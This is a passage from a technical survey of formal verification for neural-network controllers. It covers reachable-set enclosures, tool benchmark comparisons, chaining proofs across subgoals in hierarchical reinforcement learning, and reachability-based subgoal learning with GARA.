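A star set uses the same formula, but any list of linear inequalities can constrain its coefficients, instead of each lying between −1 and 1. A tool can therefore cut a star along a straight line. At the undecided ReLU in the example, it can make one star for a ≥ b and another for a < b, and the two together give the exact answer, [0, 2]. However, each undecided ReLU can double the number of stars. To avoid this, the tool can keep a single star and enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle, which gives [−0.67, 2]. Finding the extremes of a star requires solving a small optimisation problem, whereas for a zonotope it requires only a sum.

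All of these sets have flat sides, so they can only approximate curved relations. On the interval from 0 to 1, a zonotope covers the curve y = x² with a straight band at least 0.25 tall. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I, called the remainder, such that the true function always lies in p(x) + I, so it can represent this curve exactly.

Taylor models were first developed for smooth functions, but the ReLU has a corner at zero. Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, handles it with Bernstein polynomials, which approximate a function from its values at evenly spaced points. For the ReLU, such a polynomial never falls below the true function, and the gap is largest at the corner, where the ReLU is zero, so the polynomial's value there is the maximum error. For inputs in [−1, 2], this error is 0.67 with a first-order polynomial, 0.44 with a second-order one and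 0.30 with a third-order one. The tool also computes Taylor approximations where it can, and keeps whichever polynomial leaves less error after combining it with the previous layers.

| Enclosure | What it keeps | What it loses | Range of u in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Lowest and highest value of each variable | All relations between variables | [−2, 3] |
| Zonotope | Linear relations | Curvature and lopsided shapes | [−0.67, 2.33] |
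| Star set, one triangle per ReLU | Linear relations and linear limits | Curvature | [−0.67, 2] |
| Star sets, split at each ReLU | Exact behaviour of ReLU networks | Curved motion; the number of sets can explode | [0, 2] |
| Taylor model, second order | Polynomial relations | Whatever goes into the remainder | [−0.44, 2.33] |

The more important advantage of Taylor models is that the polynomial can describe the current state as a function of the starting state. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation, and contrast it with methods that enclose only the range of current states. A tool can use it to track this dependence over many steps, which helps when the starting set is large or the horizon is long. However, the polynomials can be large. A third-order polynomial in 12 variables has up to 455 terms, and the tool needs one for each state variable.

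Taylor models are still subject to wrapping, because their remainders are boxes. To limit this, when a remainder passes through several linear maps, POLAR-Express multiplies the maps together first and encloses the result in a box only once, at the end. For example, the product of eight 45-degree rotations is a full turn, so the box keeps its original size. With this method, computation time grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

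### Splitting the starting set

Almost every approximation is more accurate when the set is smaller, so a tool can cut the starting set into pieces, analyse each one and take the union of the results. In the small network, cutting the range of a at 1 gives two boxes. For a in [1, 2], the input a − b is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the linear bounds are exact. For a in [0, 1], the linear bounds give [−0.5, 2]. The union of the results for both boxes is also [−0.5, 2], which is tighter than the [−0.67, 2] obtained without the cut.

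α,β-CROWN makes such cuts only where they are needed. It tries to prove the property on the whole box, splits the box if the bounds are inconclusive, and drops each piece as soon as it has a proof. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

Everett and colleagues measured the benefit on a simulated cart whose controller had two hidden layers of five units. They compared their method, Reach-LP, with Hu and colleagues' Reach-SDP, which computes tighter bounds but takes longer. The error below is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled runs, minus 1.

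| Method | Pieces | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 9.87 s | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 20.31 s | 206 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 347.14 s | 19.35 |

Splitting the set into 16 pieces made the faster method almost as precise as the slower one, in about a thirty-fifth of the time. All versions except unsplit Reach-LP proved that the cart reaches its goal in five steps while avoiding a forbidden region. The errors are somewhat overstated because sampled runs can miss parts of the true reachable set. The cart has only two state variables, and the number of pieces rises steeply as variables are added.

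Even with splitting, error grows with the horizon. In the halving example, suppose a tool cuts the starting interval into ten pieces but still keeps separate intervals for x and u. After five steps the union is about 0.79 wide, roughly a tenth of the 7.6 it would be without splitting. But each piece still grows by half at every step, so holding the error steady would take 1.5 times as many pieces for each extra step. Keeping the link between state and action removes the cause of this growth, and splitting is better suited to whatever error remains.

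### What is decidable, and at what cost

Exact answers are possible for some systems. A ReLU network is linear for each fixed combination of active units, so an exact method can examine every combination. With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists think none exists. If the equations of motion are linear, running the loop for T steps is like running a network T times as deep. A controller with 20 ReLUs could then have 2²⁰⁰ combinations over ten steps, though usually far fewer can occur.

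These problems are slow but decidable. With nonlinear motion and no time limit, reachability is undecidable even for systems that move in discrete steps, as Wang and colleagues note. With a time limit, it is decidable in principle if each step is a polynomial. A question about a fixed number of steps then becomes a formula about real numbers, and a procedure that Alfred Tarski published in 1948 can decide any such formula. The procedure is too slow for all but tiny systems, and it doesn't in general cover sines and exponentials, which most robot models contain.

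A method is complete if it also proves every true property. Complete methods exist for neural networks, but *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes them as often needing too much computation for networks of realistic size. The paper instead uses abstract interpretation, the family of set-based methods that includes Ai2, the verifier inside GARA. Abstract interpretation is sound but incomplete. It is useful for closed loops because it returns an enclosure of the network's outputs, which the next step needs, rather than only a yes or no.

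### How the tools compare

Wang and colleagues tested POLAR-Express against six other tools on the same computer. Part of the comparison is below. "Unknown" means that the computed set was too large to settle the question, and "3 × 20" means three hidden layers of 20 units. TORA is the cart with an actuator from the FaBRIC tests.

| System | Network inputs | Hidden layers | Control steps | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV |
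|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, arrival | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 0.5 s | 2.7 s | 19.5 s | unknown |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | 50 | 2.8 s | 3.7 s | unknown | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 2 × 64 | 120 | 45.5 s | 33.5 s | 37.3 s | unknown |

POLAR-Express settled all 29 problems, while NNV, which uses star sets, settled none. Wang and colleagues tuned the other tools themselves, so the comparison isn't neutral. Their times for JuliaReach also include the overhead of a first run, which the tool's default timing leaves out.

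The hardest problem was a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables and a 3 × 64 network. Only POLAR-Express succeeded, and it took almost nine minutes. NNV failed after one step, and JuliaReach's sets grew too large after 25. CORA's sets did not contain the simulated runs, so they weren't over-approximations. Checking computed sets against simulations is worthwhile because a program can have a bug even when the method it implements is sound.

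ARCH-COMP, a friendly yearly competition, is a better basis for comparison because each team prepares its own tool and the organisers run them all on the same hardware. The 2026 edition had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. NNV and POLAR-Express did not take part. The table gives some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
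|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, arrival | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle, arrival | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude, avoidance | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
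| Quadrotor, arrival | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33.4 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

Judging by the Unicycle times, FaBRIC's gain may owe a lot to a slow baseline. Akinwande and colleagues' forward analysis took 1,158 seconds on the same car, with a starting set of the same width, and FaBRIC took 261 seconds to prove arrival. The competition tools needed 7 to 11 seconds. The comparison is rough because the controllers and computers differ.

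The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, and each has to steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal. The standard controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one with a method that updated the network on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. The difficulty of a proof can therefore depend as much on how the controller was trained as on the number of state variables.

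For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove arrival only from a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that vary. For a cart that balances a pole, no tool proved the property from the full starting set. CORA proved it after shrinking each of the set's four sides to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the sets grow too large because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, which means 500 control steps in ten seconds of balancing.

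No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although the dynamics are simple and CORA's simulations look stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety condition, which is nonlinear in the state variables because the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. The size of the starting set seems to matter at least as much. In 2023, three of Wang and colleagues' tools proved that a spacecraft with a smaller network obeyed the same kind of speed limit when it started in a square 2 metres wide at a fixed velocity. In the competition, the square is 36 metres wide and the velocity varies too. JuliaReach also succeeds on the competition version once the range of starting speeds is halved.

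Tools can also disagree because they analyse different loops. The competition's controllers hold each action until the next reading, but immrax models the network as reacting continuously. For a simple pendulum, immrax disproved the property that the other three tools proved. A simulation with a continuously reacting network does miss the goal, so both results can be correct for the loops they describe.

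When a property is false, finding a counterexample is usually quick. CORA starts with random simulations, and if one violates the property, it repeats that run with set-based analysis to rule out rounding errors. On a 12-variable aircraft model this took 7 seconds. JuliaReach started from the corner where every variable has its highest value, and found a violation in 2 seconds.

Between 2025 and 2026, the returning tools got faster on some problems, but the set of solved problems hardly changed. JuliaReach, for example, cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The networks also remain small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

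## From single subgoals to a whole plan

Separate proofs for the subgoals in a plan amount to a proof of the whole plan only if they fit together. Suppose an analyst has proved that stage *i* takes the agent from every state in a starting set Pᵢ to some state in an ending set Qᵢ. The proofs fit together if, for every stage except the last,

Qᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₊₁.

This is the chaining condition. It ensures that stage 1 always ends in a state that the proof for stage 2 covers, and the same holds at every later handover. The agent therefore reaches the final subgoal from every state in P₁.

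### Why stages that pass their tests can fail together

A plan can fail every time even though each of its controllers passes all its tests. Suppose a cart has to drive to a doorway and then stop before a wall half a metre beyond it. In tests, the first controller always reaches the doorway, at 1.2 metres per second. The second controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and its designer tested it only from speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second. From 0.5 metres per second it stops within 0.125 metres, but from 1.2 it needs 0.72 metres, so the cart hits the wall.

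Comparing Q₁ with P₂ would have exposed the problem, because Q₁ contains a speed of 1.2 metres per second and P₂ contains only speeds up to 0.5. A better proof for the second stage could extend P₂ to any speed below 1, but not to 1.2, so the first controller has to learn to slow down.

A planner that outputs only a position can't specify how fast the agent should be moving when it arrives. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) includes speed in the handover between stages of a task where a ball rolls from room to room in a simulated labyrinth. A stage counts as finished only when the ball is within 0.5 metres of a chosen point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and the next stage starts under the same conditions.

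If the planner waits for each stage to finish, something also has to detect when the agent has reached the subgoal, which is harder when the agent can't observe its full state.

### Reusing one proof for many stages

Chaining stops the error in computed sets from building up over the whole plan, because the analysis of each stage starts again from Pᵢ₊₁. However, Pᵢ₊₁ is usually larger than Qᵢ, so the next controller has to succeed from some states in which the previous stage never ends.

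Suppose the robot that halves its distance from a mark at each step, with a disturbance of up to 0.1, passes through a row of doorways one step apart. Let x now be its sideways distance from the row's centre line, and let the region at each doorway be [−0.25, 0.25]. From anywhere in this region, the robot arrives at the next doorway within 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.225 of the centre line. This is inside the next region, so a single proof covers a row of any length.

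A tool that adds 0.05 of error at each end computes a half-width of 0.275 and can't prove even one handover. More generally, if a stage turns a half-width r into ar + d, the same region can be used at every handover only if ar + d ≤ r. When a is less than 1, r must be at least d/(1 − a), which is 0.2 for the exact calculation and 0.3 for the looser tool. When a is 1 or more and d is positive, no region works, because the controller doesn't correct enough of the error left by the previous stage. GARA, which learns subgoals by reachability analysis, looks for a partition of the state space that is stable in a similar sense.

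### Funnels in robotics

Roboticists used the chaining condition long before they had neural controllers. *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) describes a robot that bats a thrown ball with a flat paddle, steers it past an obstacle and brings it to rest at a chosen spot on the paddle. No single controller could do this from every position and speed of the ball, so the robot used a collection of controllers, each of which drew the ball towards its own goal from a limited set of states, called its domain.

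They say one controller "prepares" another if its goal set lies inside the other's domain. Their method starts with the controller for the final goal and works backwards, adding controllers that prepare those already chosen. It then divides the state space so that exactly one controller is active in each part, and every switch is to a controller closer to the final one. In the terms used earlier, each domain is a must-reach set without a time limit, and the combined controller succeeds from any state in the union of the domains.

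Matthew Mason introduced the image of a funnel in 1985, comparing this kind of behaviour to sand sliding towards the bottom. The mathematical counterpart is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every run. In 1984, Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor had already introduced preimage backchaining, which plans fine robot movements by working backwards through sets of suitable starting states.

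The batting robot can switch between stages in any order. If something knocks the ball into a different domain, the controller for that domain takes over, and if the ball lands in a later stage's domain, the robot skips the stages in between. The formal argument assumes no noise, but the design can recover from large disturbances as long as the ball stays in at least one controller's domain. Burridge and colleagues used hand-designed controllers and conservative estimates of their domains. For a neural controller, the analyst first has to find a set of states from which it provably works.

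### A racing car on any track

*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan et al., 2021) applies the chaining condition to a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car. The car's state has only four variables (two position coordinates, speed and heading), but the controller receives 1,081 laser measurements of the distance to the walls. Each track consists of straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns.

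They trained a separate controller for each of these five segment types and gave each type a pre-region, where the car enters, and a post-region, where it leaves. The proof has two parts:

- **Mode safety and progress:** from every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region within a bounded number of steps without hitting a wall.
- **Switching safety:** every state in the post-region leads straight into the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

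The order of segments isn't known in advance, so switching must be safe for all 25 ordered pairs of segment types. Once that holds, five driving proofs cover every track made of these segments, whatever its length. Following the car around a whole track would require a new analysis for each layout, and error would accumulate along the way.

The stages aren't completely separate, however, because the car has to infer the current segment from its laser readings. A second network, the mode predictor, therefore chooses which controller to use. If the laser's range is short, a sharp turn looks like a straight until the car gets close, so the predictor can choose wrongly. Ivanov and colleagues analyse the predictor together with all the controllers it might select, which makes each proof harder but covers the case where the car enters a bend with the wrong controller.

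They verified that the car safely completes any track built from the five segment types. This guarantee applies to the simulation model, including its model of the laser.

### When a region hides important differences

A planner that works with regions has to ignore differences between the states inside them. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study how much this can worsen its plans. The user supplies subgoal regions, such as the doorways of a maze, and the algorithm trains policies that take the robot from one region to another. The planner then treats the regions as its states and the policies as its actions.

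Ordinary planning methods assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The maze can have this property even if the planner's simplified version of the maze doesn't. Suppose the robot can't reverse, and its next subgoal is to the right. If it is in the doorway facing right, it can drive straight on, but if it is facing left, it has to turn around first. The planner represents both cases as the same region, though how long the next stage takes depends on how the robot got there. Giving each heading its own region would require infinitely many regions.

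Their conservative algorithm, R-AVI, deals with this by using the worst state in each region. For a policy o that starts in region R, it computes

T(R, o, R′) = minimum over s in R of Σₜ γᵗ P(o first arrives in R′ after t steps | s).

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes late arrivals count for less. The algorithm combines these worst-case values with worst-case rewards r(R, o) to give each region a value:

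V(R) = maxₒ [ r(R, o) + Σ T(R, o, R′) V(R′) ], with the sum taken over the regions R′.

A second calculation uses the best state in each region. For every state in a region, the value achievable with the available policies lies between the two results.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is close to the best one if the states within each region behave alike. Let n be the number of regions, and let ε_T and ε_R be the largest gaps between the best-case and worst-case values of T and r. If nε_T < 1 − γ, the plan loses at most

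[(1 − γ)ε_R + nε_T] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ − nε_T)]

compared with the best plan that uses the same policies. A second theorem gives the same bound relative to the best possible behaviour. It requires deterministic motion, a reward only for reaching the goal, ideal policies between regions, and regions that form bottlenecks, so that every route to the goal passes through a sequence of them.

The condition on ε_T is hard to meet. Suppose motion is deterministic, and a stage takes N steps from the best state in a region and N + 1 from the worst. Then ε_T is at least γᴺ(1 − γ), so the condition requires nγᴺ < 1. With nine regions and γ = 0.99, the condition fails unless the stage takes at least 219 steps. The theorem is therefore more useful for working out what makes a region good than for certifying a particular robot, and Jothimurugan and colleagues present R-AVI mainly as a tool for theoretical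 analysis.

They also say that the worst-case values are intractable to compute in continuous spaces. Their practical algorithm, A-AVI, uses averages instead and has no guarantee. It alternates between planning and retraining, so that each policy practises from the states where the current plan leaves the robot. Without this alternation, performance was poor, and the robot often got stuck against walls at the edges of regions, in states that were very rare in training. This is the same kind of failure as when the cart arrives too fast.

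### Multiplying success probabilities

In a random environment, a stage may have only a probability of success. Suppose stage *i* succeeds with probability at least pᵢ from every state in Pᵢ, and success means ending inside Pᵢ₊₁. Writing Sᵢ for the success of stage *i*, the probability that the whole plan succeeds is

P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × …

If stage 1 succeeds, stage 2 begins somewhere in P₂, and its chance of success is at least p₂ from every state there. So P(S₂ | S₁) ≥ p₂. The same argument applies to each later stage, so the whole plan succeeds with probability at least p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × ⋯.

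This argument doesn't assume that the stages are independent, but the state has to include everything that affects the future. If a motor overheats in one stage and stays weak in the next, its temperature has to be part of the state.

Average success rates can't be multiplied this way. A controller may succeed from 95% of positions in a doorway but always fail near the left edge. If the previous stage always ends near that edge, the plan never succeeds.

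Even with valid bounds, long plans need very reliable stages. Twenty stages bounded at 0.99 each give a bound of 0.82 for the plan, and twenty at 0.95 give 0.36. To guarantee 0.95 overall, each of the twenty stages needs a bound of about 0.9974.

Neary and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a collection of controllers composable if each controller's exit set lies either wholly inside or wholly outside each entry set, so the same controllers are available next from every state in an exit set. In their high-level model, controller c moves the agent to the next region with probability p_c and otherwise fails. They prove that if each controller reaches its exit set within its time limit with probability at least p_c from every entry state, then any plan succeeds in the real environment at least as often as in the high-level model.

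The theorem is proved, but the stage probabilities in the experiments are estimates. Neary and colleagues ran each controller 300 times from random entry states and used the fraction of successes as p_c, which they acknowledge is only a rough estimate of the lower bound. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to add a confidence range. For 291 successes in 300 runs, the inequality gives a success rate of at least about 0.90 with 95% confidence. But this is a bound on the average over random entry states, whereas the theorem requires the minimum.

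The estimates were still useful for planning. In a grid version of the labyrinth, the agent had to succeed with probability 0.95, and each action had a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different one. The first plan took the shortest route, through rooms with lava. One controller on that route needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 within its training budget. The planner then switched to a longer route with five controllers, each with a target success rate of 0.99, for an overall probability of 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. The predicted success rates closely matched those in simulation.

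Training took under 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single controller. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison isn't fair, because only the split version was given the points where the stages begin and end. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the work to controllers whose only input is camera images. The team also reused controllers in a new environment and, before the agent had taken a step there, correctly predicted that the plan would meet its target.

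### Proving stage probabilities with CLAPS

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace estimated stage probabilities with proved ones. Their algorithm, CLAPS, trains each controller together with a function called a reach-avoid supermartingale, which works like a risk score. The score V must satisfy four conditions, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

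- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ λ in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ λ, the expected score after one step is at most V(x) − ε.

The score starts at 1 or less and falls on average. If it had more than a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ, its expected value would exceed 1, which the last condition rules out. The agent therefore enters an unsafe state with probability at most 1/λ. It also can't keep avoiding both the target and the unsafe states forever, because a score that keeps falling on average would eventually drop below zero. So the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

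Žikelić and colleagues tighten this bound by showing that the expected score also shrinks by some factor γ < 1 at each step (this γ isn't the discount factor). If the score needs at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, the probability of success is at least 1 − γᴺ/λ. In their example, γ is 0.99 and the score can change by at most 0.5 per step. For λ = 100, N is 198, and the bound rises from 0.99 to about 0.9986. Small gains like this matter when the bounds for many stages are multiplied together.

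This kind of proof doesn't compute a reachable set or bound the arrival time. It suits a planner that waits for each stage to finish, but not one that issues a new subgoal every *k* steps.

CLAPS begins with a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are possible stages. For each edge, it uses binary search to find the highest probability for which it can train a controller and prove the bound. It multiplies these probabilities along each path and keeps the highest product for each region. If a region's product is below the probability required for the whole task, CLAPS doesn't train controllers that start there.

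The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a three-by-three grid of rooms with random noise in every movement. The agent starts near the centre of one corner room and must reach the centre of the opposite corner room without touching a wall. CLAPS could not verify an end-to-end policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy sometimes hit a wall, and the attempt to prove a bound ran out of time.

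With regions at the room centres, CLAPS found a three-stage path that it could verify, with lower bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5% on the stages' success rates. Their product guarantees a success rate of only about 33% for the whole task, even though the environment has just two state variables. The true rate may be much higher, since none of the plotted runs of the three controllers touches a wall.

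CLAPS also requires the equations of motion and the noise distribution. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) requires only a simulator for each room and a map of how the rooms connect. Its guarantees are statistical and hold up to a stated error with a stated confidence. It describes each handover by a probability distribution over entry states that depends only on the door the agent uses. This restores the Markov property for a planner with a small memory, but it would be wrong for the cart if its exit speed from one room affects its entry speed into the next.

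### Does splitting the task make verification easier?

The racing car is good evidence that splitting helps with long horizons, because a fixed set of proofs covers tracks of any length. The Nine Rooms result is harder to interpret. The end-to-end policy actually hit walls, so the three-stage version may have been easier to verify partly because its controllers were better. Separating the two effects would require verifying the same controllers both in stages and as a whole.

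More stages don't always give a better guarantee. CLAPS verified one controller that crosses two room boundaries in a single stage, with a bound of 57.7%. It also verified the same journey as two shorter stages, with bounds of 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to 53.6%.

Sometimes it is enough to split the proof and leave the task whole. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) compares two ways of checking that a neural controller always keeps the system within a given set of states. Checking the controller and its environment together took about a minute for the smallest networks and timed out after an hour for larger ones. Dividing the proof into parts took a couple of seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) similarly uses a sequence of certificates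 to make a learned spacecraft controller easier to verify.

Splitting the task also makes it possible to reuse controllers. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) starts from a fixed collection of trained controllers and looks for a verified way to combine them for a new task. This avoids training a single controller for the whole task, which takes steeply more effort as tasks become more complex.

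However, someone has to choose the regions between stages, and their size is a trade-off. A small region is hard for the previous controller to reach, while a large one contains more starting states from which the next controller might fail. In Jothimurugan and colleagues' mazes, small doorway regions worked best and regions that filled whole rooms did poorly. Training was quick with small squares at the room centres, but the final routes were worse because the robot couldn't cut diagonally across rooms.

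Regions in the wrong place can also make a proof fail. In Nine Rooms, the simplest route passed through the bottom right room, but CLAPS couldn't verify it. CLAPS had to try many possible stages, with a time limit of four hours for each, to find the route that worked. Jothimurugan and colleagues also tried 20 randomly placed regions, each linked to its seven nearest neighbours. With these regions, the robot did much better than with HIRO, but needed many more training samples than with hand-picked doorways.

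Ivanov and colleagues automate the choice for the racing car. Their algorithm simulates the controllers and records which states lead to a crash and which states lead to which others. It then looks for boxes consistent with these records and passes them to the verifier, which tries to prove that they work.

Boxes are simple to check, but they can leave out many good starting states. The cart that brakes at 1 metre per second squared can safely approach a wall at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, and at up to 1.4 from a metre away. A box that covers both distances must limit the speed to 1 metre per second throughout.

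## Learning the subgoals themselves by reachability analysis

GARA (Goal Abstraction via Reachability Analysis) works out the regions from the controller's behaviour while the agent is still learning, whereas a person who draws them on a floor plan has to guess what the controller can do. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, designed it to group states from which the controller reaches the same target, and to split a region when the controller reaches the target from only part of it.

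### How GARA divides the state space

GARA partitions the state space into box-shaped regions that never overlap and together contain every state. At first there is only one region, the whole space, so the planner has nothing to choose between. A clustering method therefore separates the states that the agent has visited most often from the rest. In a U-shaped maze, for example, it separated the left half, which the agent had explored most, from the right half.

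Learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The planner looks up which region G the agent is in and picks a target region G′. There are only a few regions, so it can keep the value of each choice in a table.
2. The controller acts for up to *k* steps and earns a reward for entering G′.
3. After the episode, GARA trains a forward model on the recorded runs. This is a small neural network, F(s, G′), that predicts where the agent will be after *k* steps if it starts at s and heads for G′.
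4. For each pair (G, G′) that the agent travelled between in that episode, GARA waits until the forward model's error is stable, which suggests that the controller has settled too. It then checks whether all of G leads into G′, and splits G if only part of it does.

Let R(G, G′) be the set of states the agent can be in *k* steps after starting in G and heading for G′. The partition is stable if

R(G, G′) ⊆ G′ for every pair of regions G and G′.

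Taken literally, this requires the agent to get from any region to any other in *k* steps, which is impossible in a maze that takes longer to cross. The short workshop version, Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, gives a more workable condition:

R(G, G′) ⊆ G′ or R(G, G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

The condition also allows regions in which no state reaches the target. A region that meets the condition can't group states that differ in whether the next stage succeeds from them. For example, it can't include both doorway states facing right and states facing left if only those facing right reach the next room in time.

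To check a whole box-shaped region at once, GARA passes it to Ai2, which encloses the forward model's outputs layer by layer. GARA needs to find the part of G that lies in the must-reach set of G′. Zadem and colleagues knew of no tool that computes such a set directly for a network, so they test boxes forwards and split in half any that give a mixed result.

### Splitting a region

Suppose the state is a single number, and the forward model for the current target is F(s) = s + 1.5. The starting region is [0, 4] and the target is [3, 6]. For each box, GARA computes the share of the enclosure R̃ that lies in the target:

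r = volume(R̃ ∩ G′) / volume(R̃).

In one dimension, volume is just length. If r is above an upper threshold, GARA puts the box on its list of reaching sets. If r is below a lower threshold, the box goes on the list of missing sets. Otherwise GARA halves the box and tests each half. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the calculation runs like this:

| Starting box | Predicted states | Length inside the target | Ratio | Result |
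|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 4] | [1.5, 5.5] | 2.5 of 4 | 0.625 | halve |
| [2, 4] | [3.5, 5.5] | 2 of 2 | 1 | reaches |
| [0, 2] | [1.5, 3.5] | 0.5 of 2 | 0.25 | halve |
| [0, 1] | [1.5, 2.5] | 0 of 1 | 0 | misses |
| [1, 2] | [2.5, 3.5] | 0.5 of 1 | 0.5 | halve |
| [1, 1.5] | [2.5, 3] | 0 of 0.5 | 0 | misses |
| [1.5, 2] | [3, 3.5] | 0.5 of 0.5 | 1 | reaches |

After three rounds of halving, the algorithm has found the boundary at s = 1.5. The split also gives the planner a useful new subgoal, the region [1.5, 4], from which the next stage always reaches [3, 6]. If the robot moves 1.5 units per stage whatever its target, a robot that starts in [0, 1.5] lands in [1.5, 3] after one stage, which is inside the new region. It therefore always reaches [3, 6] in two stages, whereas the original single stage sometimes failed.

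The halving found the boundary exactly because 1.5 happens to fall on a cut. With F(s) = s + 1.4, the boundary is at 1.6. The ratios for the boxes that contain it then cycle through 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 without ever passing either threshold. GARA's published pseudocode has no other stopping rule, so in exact arithmetic the halving would never end. Its successor, STAR, sets a maximum depth.

In several dimensions, each cut halves one side of the box. Zadem and colleagues note that a higher upper threshold makes the reaching sets more precise but more numerous. Extra regions give the planner more to learn, since it needs a value for every pair of regions.

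GARA also doesn't split a region unless the agent left it in the last episode, even if a split elsewhere has affected it. Suppose an earlier stage takes the robot from [−2, 0] to [1, 3], so it always reached the old region [0, 4]. After the split at 1.5, the robot could end up in either new region, so the stage isn't guaranteed to reach a particular one. Zadem and colleagues accept this because the forward model is only an approximation, and argue that splitting too eagerly would be counterproductive. GARA can repair the earlier region in a later episode, but until then the chaining condition may fail for a plan that passes through it.

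### GARA in simulated mazes

Each state in the experiments consisted of position and velocity along two axes. The agent could accelerate in any of four directions and received a reward only at the exit. The planner set a new target every five steps (*k* = 5), roughly how long the agent needed to leave a room. The forward model had two layers of 16 neurons each.

Zadem and colleagues ran GARA 20 times and compared it with four other planners. One used hand-drawn regions, and the other three chose raw states as subgoals: a plain version, one with a memory network, and their own implementation of HIRO. All five used the same type of controller. On the U-shaped maze, GARA's success rate came close to that of the planner with hand-drawn regions, while the three planners without regions didn't learn the task in the time allowed.

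This is good evidence that a few well-placed regions help when rewards are rare, but weaker evidence for reachability analysis in particular, because the hand-drawn regions did at least as well in the end. GARA started improving earlier, though, because the hand-drawn partition had more regions to explore at the start.

In one randomly chosen run, GARA made a distinction that someone drawing regions on a floor plan could easily have missed. It split the top-left corner of the U-shaped maze by whether the agent was moving right. An agent already moving right could get round the corner into the other half, so velocity mattered there. GARA didn't split any other region by velocity.

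Regions learned in one maze also helped in others. GARA carried its partition from the U-shaped maze to a four-room maze and refined it around the new walls. It learned better than it did from scratch and nearly matched the result for hand-drawn regions. Transferring the planner's network weights did not help HIRO. In a larger N-shaped maze, the transferred partition beat the hand-drawn one. Zadem and colleagues attribute this to the hand-drawn regions leaving the middle section too large for the controller to handle. When they only swapped the start and exit of the U-shaped maze, transfer gave GARA a faster start but about the same final performance.

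### STAR adds a third agent

GARA can get stuck before it makes its first useful split. Its early regions are large and often far away, so an untrained controller may never reach its target region. Without successful runs, GARA never refines the partition, and the targets stay too hard to reach. Zadem (2024), in *Goal Abstraction via Reachability Analysis in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to GARA's assumption that the controller already succeeds.

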